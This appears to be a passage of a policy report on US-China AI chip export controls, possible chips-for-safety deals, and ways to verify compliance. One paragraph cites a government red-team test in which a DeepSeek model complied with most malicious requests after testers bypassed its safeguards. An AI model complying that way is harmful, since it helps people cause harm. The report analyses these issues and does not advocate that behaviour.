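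The Cold War gives this argument mixed support. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States was then far ahead in warheads. But Moscow had rejected international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. A weaker power may fear that an agreement will make its weakness permanent. It is also unclear why Washington, with a two-year lead, would agree to constrain its own models.

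Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues on safety grounds for tighter controls. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, it says, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and more leverage over Beijing. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

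Those figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but not that American developers would use a longer lead to work on safety. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially from tighter controls, and the paper's proposed action against companies that copy the abilities of American models would protect Anthropic's sales. Bessent, who doesn't sell models, shares part of the paper's reasoning. He doubted in May that the two countries would be having "the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us", according to the online magazine Domino Theory.

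Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic does not explain in its paper how safety talks would continue under the tougher controls it wants. In a post that Domino Theory quotes, he says that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether a large lead is safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical model in which extra competitors make an AI race more or less dangerous, depending on conditions. He also expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation, including any future use of the chips to check compliance, though he concedes that the controls might be worthwhile despite this.

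In the one test of Triolo's prediction so far, the remote access rule did not stop the presidents from discussing AI in Shenzhen. It is harder to judge whether tighter controls have made technical exchanges less frank, because the two governments have disclosed little about any such exchanges.

### Paying for a pact, or keeping chips out of it

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 but had changed his mind by 2026, partly because of a visit to China. He told The Wire China that loosening the controls in return for a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering", though he would not give them up for nothing. He thinks Washington would lose little, because the controls have left China only about six months behind. He also calls them "an act of aggression" that Beijing can hardly overlook when Americans propose cooperation.

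Mallaby worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with McGuire, he points out that Anthropic and OpenAI cut off hackers who were using their models in a cyberattack in Mexico, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so an American ban on them would achieve little without a Chinese one.

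Mallaby's evidence that China might agree comes from about 30 conversations over eight days, in which people often raised AI safety before he did. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. The conversations show that some influential people in China take the risks seriously, which McGuire does not deny, but they are much weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping would sign.

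Mallaby's model for a pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and could get help with civilian nuclear power. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him the comparison was weak. Civilian and military AI are much harder to tell apart than a civilian reactor and a bomb, so a treaty would struggle to define what it forbids. The same difficulty applies to offering chips in exchange for safety commitments, since Washington would be supplying computing power for both civilian and military uses.

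Singer favours talks on testing models for extreme risks but would reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, as he says the United States did in 2024. He points out that Chinese researchers, including those at Shanghai AI Lab, now do serious work on those risks. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the lab's evaluations produced results similar to Anthropic's. If China is adopting safeguards for its own reasons, the United States may not need to offer chips in return for them.

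A trade of better chips for limits on China's open models would suit Mallaby, but MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour a modest dialogue, rule out almost exactly that. They also consider the export controls outdated. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) calls them "a policy of the past", arguing that Beijing would rather use weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently.

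If MacCarthy is right, the United States would not get much from China in exchange for chips. A government that discourages its own companies from ordering H200 chips is unlikely to give up anything important to get more of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, which lowers the value of each extra chip. Chinese companies place more value on the chips, and Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". But any safety commitment would come from Beijing, which seems to care more about chipmaking equipment and a dependable supply.

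### What Chinese scholars ask for

Chinese scholars who write about the talks mostly want equal treatment, and few say what China should get in return for safety commitments. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that when each country seeks security through a technological lead, both can end up less secure. She favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods if it is reciprocal, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes bringing Britain, France and Russia into the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and agreeing "red lines" for AI in nuclear command. Neither scholar makes safety commitments conditional on chips in the summaries by aisafetychina, which cautions that the scholars' views are not official positions.

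Sun's colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks for less, namely no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The November rule on remote access was such a restriction. She criticises Washington for treating Chinese AI as a threat while asking to discuss shared risks, and Beijing for calling for substantive talks without publicly setting out an agenda.

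The Fudan researchers who called chips a test of sincerity come closest to linking chip access to safety commitments. Even they expect a series of technical talks on specific issues rather than Washington lifting the controls all at once.

### Why the exchange is hard to arrange

In such a trade, the United States would ship chips, and China would promise to test its most powerful models and withhold the dangerous ones. Washington could refuse to send more chips, but it could not recover those already in Chinese data centres, which would keep working for years. China would have to keep its promise every time a company finished a model, and could abandon it the day after the last delivery. Washington would therefore want to see China keep the promise before it shipped anything. Beijing would want the chips first, because it could not take back test results it had already shared or recover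 the time its companies had lost. McGuire thinks compliance would be "impossible to verify", which would make waiting for proof pointless.

The two governments also judge gains relative to each other, so the United States, unlike an ordinary seller, minds if the buyer benefits from the purchase. A pledge that kept a dangerous model away from terrorists would make both countries safer by a similar amount, but the chips traded for it would narrow the United States' lead over China. A government that cared only about its relative position would refuse every deal of this kind. The two countries' bargain over rare earths shows that neither government cares only about relative position, but both give it a lot of weight.

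McGuire and Mallaby disagree mainly about how much an American lead matters. In their debate, McGuire said that a larger lead is always better than a smaller one. Mallaby answered that a lead of three to six months is short, and that how a country uses its models may matter more than how early it gets them. McGuire partly agreed, but said that no advantage in using models could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. Mallaby is judging the controls by the lead they have produced so far, while McGuire is judging them by the lead he expects.

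Nobody knows what share of exported chips would be used for military work. A Chinese cloud company might rent a few hundred of its chips to a PLA contractor without telling the exporter, and perhaps without knowing that the work was for the PLA.

Another objection is that trading away a control weakens the reason for having it. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that American law ties these controls to real national security concerns or specific foreign policy aims, and that governments historically did not bargain with them. If Washington traded a control for a promise about model testing, the Dutch government, for example, might ask why ASML should still lose sales in the name of security.

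### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the parts of the problem fit together. Suppose a Chinese safety pledge is worth B = 10 to the United States if China keeps it, and the probability that China does so is p = 0.6. Supplying the chips costs the United States C = 2 in commercial lead. It also does military harm of M = 20 × s, where s is the share of the chips that ends up in military use. On average, the United States gains

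p × B − C − M = 0.6 × 10 − 2 − 20s = 4 − 20s.

The deal benefits the United States only if s is below 0.2. The United States gains 4 if there is no military use and loses 6 if s is 0.5. If negotiators know only that s is between 0 and 0.5, they cannot tell whether the deal would benefit the United States, and honest, competent people could disagree about it.

More trust would help, but not enough. If the chance of compliance, p, rose to 0.9, the limit on s would rise to 0.35. Certain compliance would raise it only to 0.4, which is still within the range of uncertainty for s. If p is 0.2 or lower, the deal fails even if no chips reach the PLA.

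B is also easy to overestimate, because it should include only what China would not have done anyway. The Wire China's interviewer asked Mallaby whether talks were necessary if Beijing was likely to restrict its most dangerous models for its own reasons. Mallaby replied that China might restrict such a model at home and still let companies publish it abroad. In that case, the pledge worth trading chip access for is one to restrict foreign release, and B for a general promise to be careful is much less than 10.

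The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that harm rises in proportion to s. Adapting a language model to military documents takes only a server or two, so the first few chips could bring the PLA much of the benefit. Under the formula M = 20√s, harm rises steeply at first and reaches the same level as before if every chip goes to the military. The deal is then worthwhile only if s is below 0.04. In a shipment of 100,000 chips, it would stop being worthwhile once the military had 4,000, compared with 20,000 under the first formula.

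But the PLA can already get small numbers of chips, and only the harm a deal adds should count against the deal. If the PLA already had a tenth as many chips as the whole shipment, it would have most of the early benefit before the deal began, and the limit on s would go back up to about 0.17. The limit would be higher still if the military advantage came mainly from very large numbers of chips, as it might for a force running tens of thousands of AI agents.

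| How military harm grows | Formula for M | The deal pays if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to s | 20s | 0.20 |
| Fast at first | 20√s | 0.04 |
| Fast at first, but the PLA already has a tenth as many chips as the shipment | 20√(s + 0.1) − 20√0.1 | 0.17 |
| Slowly at first | 20s² | 0.45 |

An accurate figure for s would therefore not settle the argument. At s = 0.1, the deal is worth making in three of the four rows but not in the other. Negotiators would also need to know what extra chips would let the PLA do that it cannot do now. Nor does s count military use of published models. If a Chinese company used its chips only for civilian work but published the model it trained on them, s would be zero, and the PLA could still download the model.

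### Beijing's fear of another cut-off

Beijing would have to weigh a similar trade. Its companies would gain computing power, and in return it would accept limits on their models or tell Americans more about how those models behave. But after Washington's reversals over the H20, Beijing could not know how long the supply would last. A Chinese company that built its business on Nvidia chips would need replacements, software updates and newer chips for years. If Washington cut these off, the company would have lost time it could have spent adapting its programs to Huawei's chips, and Huawei would have lost the sales. The researchers at Fudan University therefore doubt that China will build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable.

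The harm to China would depend on when chips were withheld as well as how many. If Washington cut off supplies during a crisis over Taiwan, or when a company had half finished a data centre, it could do far more damage than the same cut in a quiet year. China could protect itself by stockpiling chips, but a large stockpile is what would worry Washington most, because the PLA could draw on it.

An American president could do little to calm this fear. The Blackwell ban in the defence bill would bind him whatever he had promised, and his successor could reverse his other commitments. China's leadership changes less often, but no independent court or legislature would stop it from dropping a pledge.

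If Chinese laboratories explained how they test a model for cyberattack skills, Beijing would face a similar uncertainty, because it could not tell how much of that information would reach American military planners. Cai's demand that both sides disclose the same things would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Stages, rented chips and separate deals

Delivery in stages would limit what either side could lose at once. In the invented example, suppose harm is proportional again and s is 0.3. A single shipment then loses the United States 2 on average. Now divide the shipment into five. If China keeps its pledge throughout, the United States gains 10 − 2 − 6 = 2. If China breaks the pledge at the start and Washington notices before the second delivery, the United States loses only a fifth of the full cost of 8, or 1.6. The average becomes

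0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.56.

A deal that was not worth making in one shipment is now slightly worth making in five.

This improvement depends on noticing a breach quickly, which may not be realistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes even the current conditions on H200 sales as hard to audit once the chips are in China. Stages also help least where the military worry is greatest. If harm grows fast at first, as in the square-root formula, the first fifth of the chips does about 45% of the military harm. One dangerous open-weight model, published between deliveries, could undo most of what the United States had hoped to gain. After the final delivery, China would have no more chips to lose by cheating. An annual quota with no fixed end would be better than five shipments, but Chinese companies would then have to plan data centres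 around permission that might lapse in any year.

Rented computing power is easier to take back. McGuire conceded in the debate that letting Chinese companies train models on American cloud services may have an advantage, because the United States could cut off their access at any time. Mallaby asked whether it could do so without knowing which accounts were Chinese, and McGuire acknowledged that the controls had loopholes. A deal could require customers to identify themselves, and companies that now hide behind front accounts might accept this in return for lawful access. But ending the rental would not erase a model the customer had already trained and downloaded.

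For Beijing, rented chips would be the least reliable kind of access. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the United States ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model three days after its release, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public altogether. The order has since been lifted. Trust in American AI services was low in China anyway. Xiao writes that Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor.

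The more easily the United States can end a form of access, the less China will give for it. Chipmaking equipment would be the most valuable thing the United States could offer, but also the hardest to take back, because it stays useful long after delivery. A staged deal can shift the risk that the other side backs out from one government to the other, but it can't protect both.

Separate deals for separate topics avoid some of this. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes how the September summit put tariffs, AI incidents and military crisis communications into different channels, so that a dispute in one need not stop the others. Separate deals also let the governments exchange similar concessions and respond in kind if one is withdrawn. If China stops shipping rare earths, the United States can stop shipping something else the same week. If one country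 breaks a promise to warn the other about AI accidents, the other can stop giving warnings. Some safety measures need no concession in return. McGuire recalls that Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on locks that stop anyone from setting off a stolen nuclear weapon, because each wanted the other's weapons to be secure.

Separate deals would probably not produce the commitment Mallaby most wants. Publishing open models has helped Chinese companies win users around the world, and no American safety promise would make up for losing that advantage. Washington would have to offer something Beijing wanted more, such as chipmaking equipment or lasting access to the best chips, but Congress is trying to restrict both.

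## What could be verified, and what inspection would reveal

An agreement on AI chips is worth little if neither government can tell whether the other is complying. Inspectors could probably locate most of the chips, and with equipment still in development they might also detect a very large training run. The US government is most worried about military use of a model's output, which inspectors would have almost no way to detect.

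### Why governments refuse inspectors

Two rivals that both build weapons often end up poorer and no safer, so both could gain by agreeing to build fewer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they rarely agree because inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a government can show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect.

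Coe and Vaynman express the temptation to cheat as an inequality. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race. G is what the cheat gains if its secret arming succeeds, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. With invented values of S = 10, G = 50, λ = 0.1, k = 1 and δ = 0.9, τ must be at least 0.32 to deter cheating. If spies and satellites catch only one attempt in ten, τ is 0.1 without inspectors, so the two sides need them. But the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would do better by breaking the agreement and attacking.

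They use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as an example, arguing that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, not because it was hiding banned weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count from outside.

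### AI chips compared with nuclear technology

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), sort weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated fall into a "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail.

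Distinguishability can be judged by physical appearance, by how much civilian and military development overlap, by where the technology is deployed, and by how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Military and civilian AI chips are hard to tell apart by any of these criteria. Armed forces use the same chips as businesses and adapt the same models, an army base may host a commercial data centre, and switching a chip to military work only requires new software. Integration is also high.

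Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders have to inspect it. But countries use nuclear technology for only a few purposes and mostly keep it separate from their other activities, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military danger. West Germany eventually accepted the inspections.

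Inspectors can also measure uranium. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and inspectors can tell the difference by testing a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can weigh the material and check whether any has gone missing. An AI chip does not change physically when its user switches from civilian to military work, and no known number of chips corresponds to one weapon.

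Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI. Their evidence covers 24 technologies, but only five cases, a small sample, fall in the dead zone: drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, and the later history of space technology and biotechnology. Of these, only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The study leaves out microprocessors because they are components and not weapons, so its conclusion about AI rests on analogy.

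Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, were in underground silos, and agreement became easier. Military AI might also become easier to distinguish if armed forces moved their AI work into separate data centres, as the Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" proposal would partly do. However, foreign inspectors would be less likely to gain access to those data centres than to any others.

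### What each check could answer

Most of the ratings below come from two studies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers checks that US officials could introduce within about a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with how rival states could oversee thousands of chips working for months.

| Check | Where is a chip? | Is a large training run under way? | Does the output serve an army? | Readiness |
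|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | Partly | No | No | Relatively established, but low effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Signal delay | Roughly | No | No | New, with high effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Established, with high effectiveness for location (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Power and network monitoring | No | Probably | No | Needs research and suitable devices (Baker and colleagues) |
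| Records of training runs | No | Yes, for declared runs | Sometimes | Has unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Declarations of workloads | No | If honest | If honest | Relatively established, but low effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |

### Chip counts and sales records

Auditors could pick serial numbers at random and follow each chip through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs to the building where it should be. But sellers can forge these papers, and many chips pass through small resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

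*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of trying to find secret data centres. New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. But American officials could not count Huawei's Ascend chips without records from SMIC, and Beijing would have to consent to sharing those records.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has secretly passed 1,000 of them to someone else. If inspectors ask for 30 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

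1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If the company has diverted only 100 chips, the chance of detection falls to 26%. A diversion too small to catch reliably could still supply a military laboratory. The check also would not detect an owner who kept every chip in place and rented some of them to the PLA.

### Location by signal delay

A landmark server, whose location is known, sends a chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that another machine cannot answer for it. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

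Around a landmark in Singapore, that circle includes the data centres of southern Malaysia but no part of mainland China. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay the reply from a nearby chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks can narrow the area, but considers such network methods insufficient on their own.

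According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on checking locations over mobile networks, each extra millisecond allowed for a chip's reply lets a smuggler hide about 100 km of fibre. On default 5G settings, honest replies took between 27 and 57 milliseconds. A verifier who accepted any reply within 57 milliseconds would give a chip that could answer in 27 an extra 30 milliseconds, enough for a 3,000 km relay. The paper proposes a faster type of 5G service, which in simulation let the verifier reject every reply sent through a 300 km relay. A chip that missed a check would stop computing until it passed the next one, so a network fault would not disable it permanently.

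Avellar and Grunewald expect the internet version to be cheap, at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The tracking that the Chip Security Act would require could use this method. The method does not work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse. It also fails if someone copies a chip's secret key, because a small computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China.

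The location check works best against smuggling, where a chip's presence in China is itself the violation. It is much less useful for H200s that the United States has licensed for China. Even a reply within one millisecond would only place a chip within 100 km of the server it replied to. Around Beijing, that area includes internet companies, universities and the PLA's headquarters. An exact location would still not show who was using the chip or for what.

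### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors can read serial numbers, count racks and compare both with the owner's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but hard to scale, because it takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In Avellar and Grunewald's account of the alleged scheme, the men set out non-working copies of servers with realistic labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A careful inspector would switch the servers on and have the chips identify themselves with their secret keys. Video inspections are cheaper, but the owner could send artificial footage of a compliant data centre. Auditors can make this harder by asking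 staff to do something unexpected on camera.

A visit works only if inspectors know where to go. IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites in Iraq in the 1980s and missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt estimate assumes nobody is trying to hide the building. It also depends on one open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

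Satellites are therefore useful for finding the largest projects, but no protection against the many military jobs that need only a few servers.

Inspection would also reveal much that the agreement did not cover. An American team at Huawei's data centre in Horinger could learn how well the company links its chips and which parts it still lacks, which would help Washington write better export controls. Serial numbers on smuggled Nvidia chips could lead prosecutors to the suppliers. Chinese inspectors in Virginia might learn how Google arranges its largest clusters and where a saboteur could cut their power or cooling. If they got into the computers, they might steal a model. Each government would therefore have reason to refuse inspections even if it was keeping the agreement.

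### Power and network monitoring

Training one large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while answering customers' questions (inference) usually needs much smaller groups of chips, which can work separately. Power meters and network taps, which copy network traffic, could therefore help show whether a large training run was under way. The difference is becoming less clear because some training now consists largely of a model attempting problems and learning from its successes, and the attempts are themselves inference.

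Power readings can also test an owner's declarations. If a company says its chips were idle but the site drew nearly full power, something is wrong. But small jobs can fall within the meters' margin of error. In a data centre with 10,000 H200s and meters accurate to within 5%, the work of 500 chips could go unnoticed. That is enough to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to military documents about 120 times a month.

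*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would be less intrusive than attaching a device to every server. But the paper presents the result only as raw evidence of computing use, and other checks would have to establish what the computing was for.

Baker and colleagues hope to reduce the risk of spying with equipment that both governments have examined. It would analyse the measurements in private and show inspectors only whether they matched the rules. Engineers still have to design or choose the meters and taps, make them tamper-proof and build small computing clusters that both sides trust. After the dispute over the H20's alleged backdoors, Chinese officials would probably be slow to trust any American device.

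### Records of training runs

Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose a few intervals at random, rerun the training for each one with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. A false record would probably fail this check, but small differences between chips can also change the result, and a dishonest developer might design data that lets a false record pass.

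Repeating 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 H200s about a month. The inspectors' equipment would also have to handle the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Checking the training data comes closest to revealing a military purpose, because a large set of radar images or captured documents would be hard to justify for shopping research. But Baker and colleagues point out that verifying 90% of a frontier model's data is very different from verifying all of it. Even a small unverified part could matter. Inspectors would also receive no record if the PLA later adapted a civilian model on its own server. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

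### Declarations of workloads

The simplest check is to ask customers what they are doing and compare the answer with their known business. A small furniture company that rents 5,000 H200s should attract attention, but a front company can choose a business that would plausibly need that much computing power.

Cloud companies can at least measure how much computing each customer uses:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips.

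At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H200s rented for 30 days do about 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could compare this total with a legal limit, although a customer might split the work among several providers. The total would be the same whether the chips were translating hotel reviews or intercepted radio messages. A foreign inspector would have to read the text to tell the two apart, and no armed force would allow that.

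A chip could instead keep a signed record of the programs it ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give inspectors the fullest view, but it has severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Chinese officials could reasonably see an Nvidia chip that reported its activity to Americans as the backdoor they had warned about. Even a perfect record would show only which programs ran, not what their results were used for.

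People who work on a military project often know its purpose, so interviews, whistleblowers and spies may reveal things that instruments can't. Governments could also use these methods sooner than new hardware. But a small project has few people who could talk, and a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about work for the PLA would risk a long prison sentence.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Dual use is a much bigger obstacle to a ban on military AI than to a limit on computing. If both countries prohibited training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the limit would apply to Google, Alibaba, the Pentagon and the PLA. An inspector who found a larger run could identify it as a violation without knowing who had ordered it.

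The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial precedent. It capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, whatever their missions. Battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships, so the cap did not restrict merchant shipbuilding. A limit on AI computing, by contrast, would fall mostly on civilians, who do most of it.

A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 H200s for more than nine months, on a site drawing roughly 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Inspectors would still have to determine whether the chips were training one model or serving chatbot users, but not which users worked for an army. Because inspectors could ask for less information, an agreement might be safe enough for both sides to accept even where Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would prevent a ban on military use.

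Verifying a cap on each country's total computing power would mainly require counting chips and finding hidden ones. The cap would also restrict the civilian capacity that either government could take over in a war. The difficulty is choosing the limit, because an equal cap near China's present level would make the United States shut down most of its AI chips, while a freeze at current levels would leave China with about a seventh of American capacity. Japan accepted a lower limit in the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave it three battleship tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but it announced its withdrawal in 1934.

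A lower limit is harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numbers. The loosest prohibit training above 10²⁷ operations, which would not have affected most of the Claude models released in 2026. The strictest prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations and would monitor groups of chips as small as about 16 H100s, the number one PLA laboratory wanted. A thousand H200s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, inside a building that looks ordinary from above. Better algorithms make this problem worse every year. Limits high enough to verify would therefore not affect most present military uses, though they could still restrain both countries' largest future models.

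Researchers have done less work on how two hostile governments would check each other. Avellar and Grunewald write mainly for American export officials, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave mutual verification out of their analysis. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, deals directly with verification between the two countries and draws on their past cooperation.

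Politics may matter as much as equipment. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead limiting what states do with technologies in the dead zone and watching for the effects. A promise not to attack power grids would suit this approach fairly well, because a blackout is visible even if the attacker can't be identified. The Shenzhen understanding that humans should be involved in major military action suits it badly, because a missile strike causes the same damage whether a general ordered it or software launched it.
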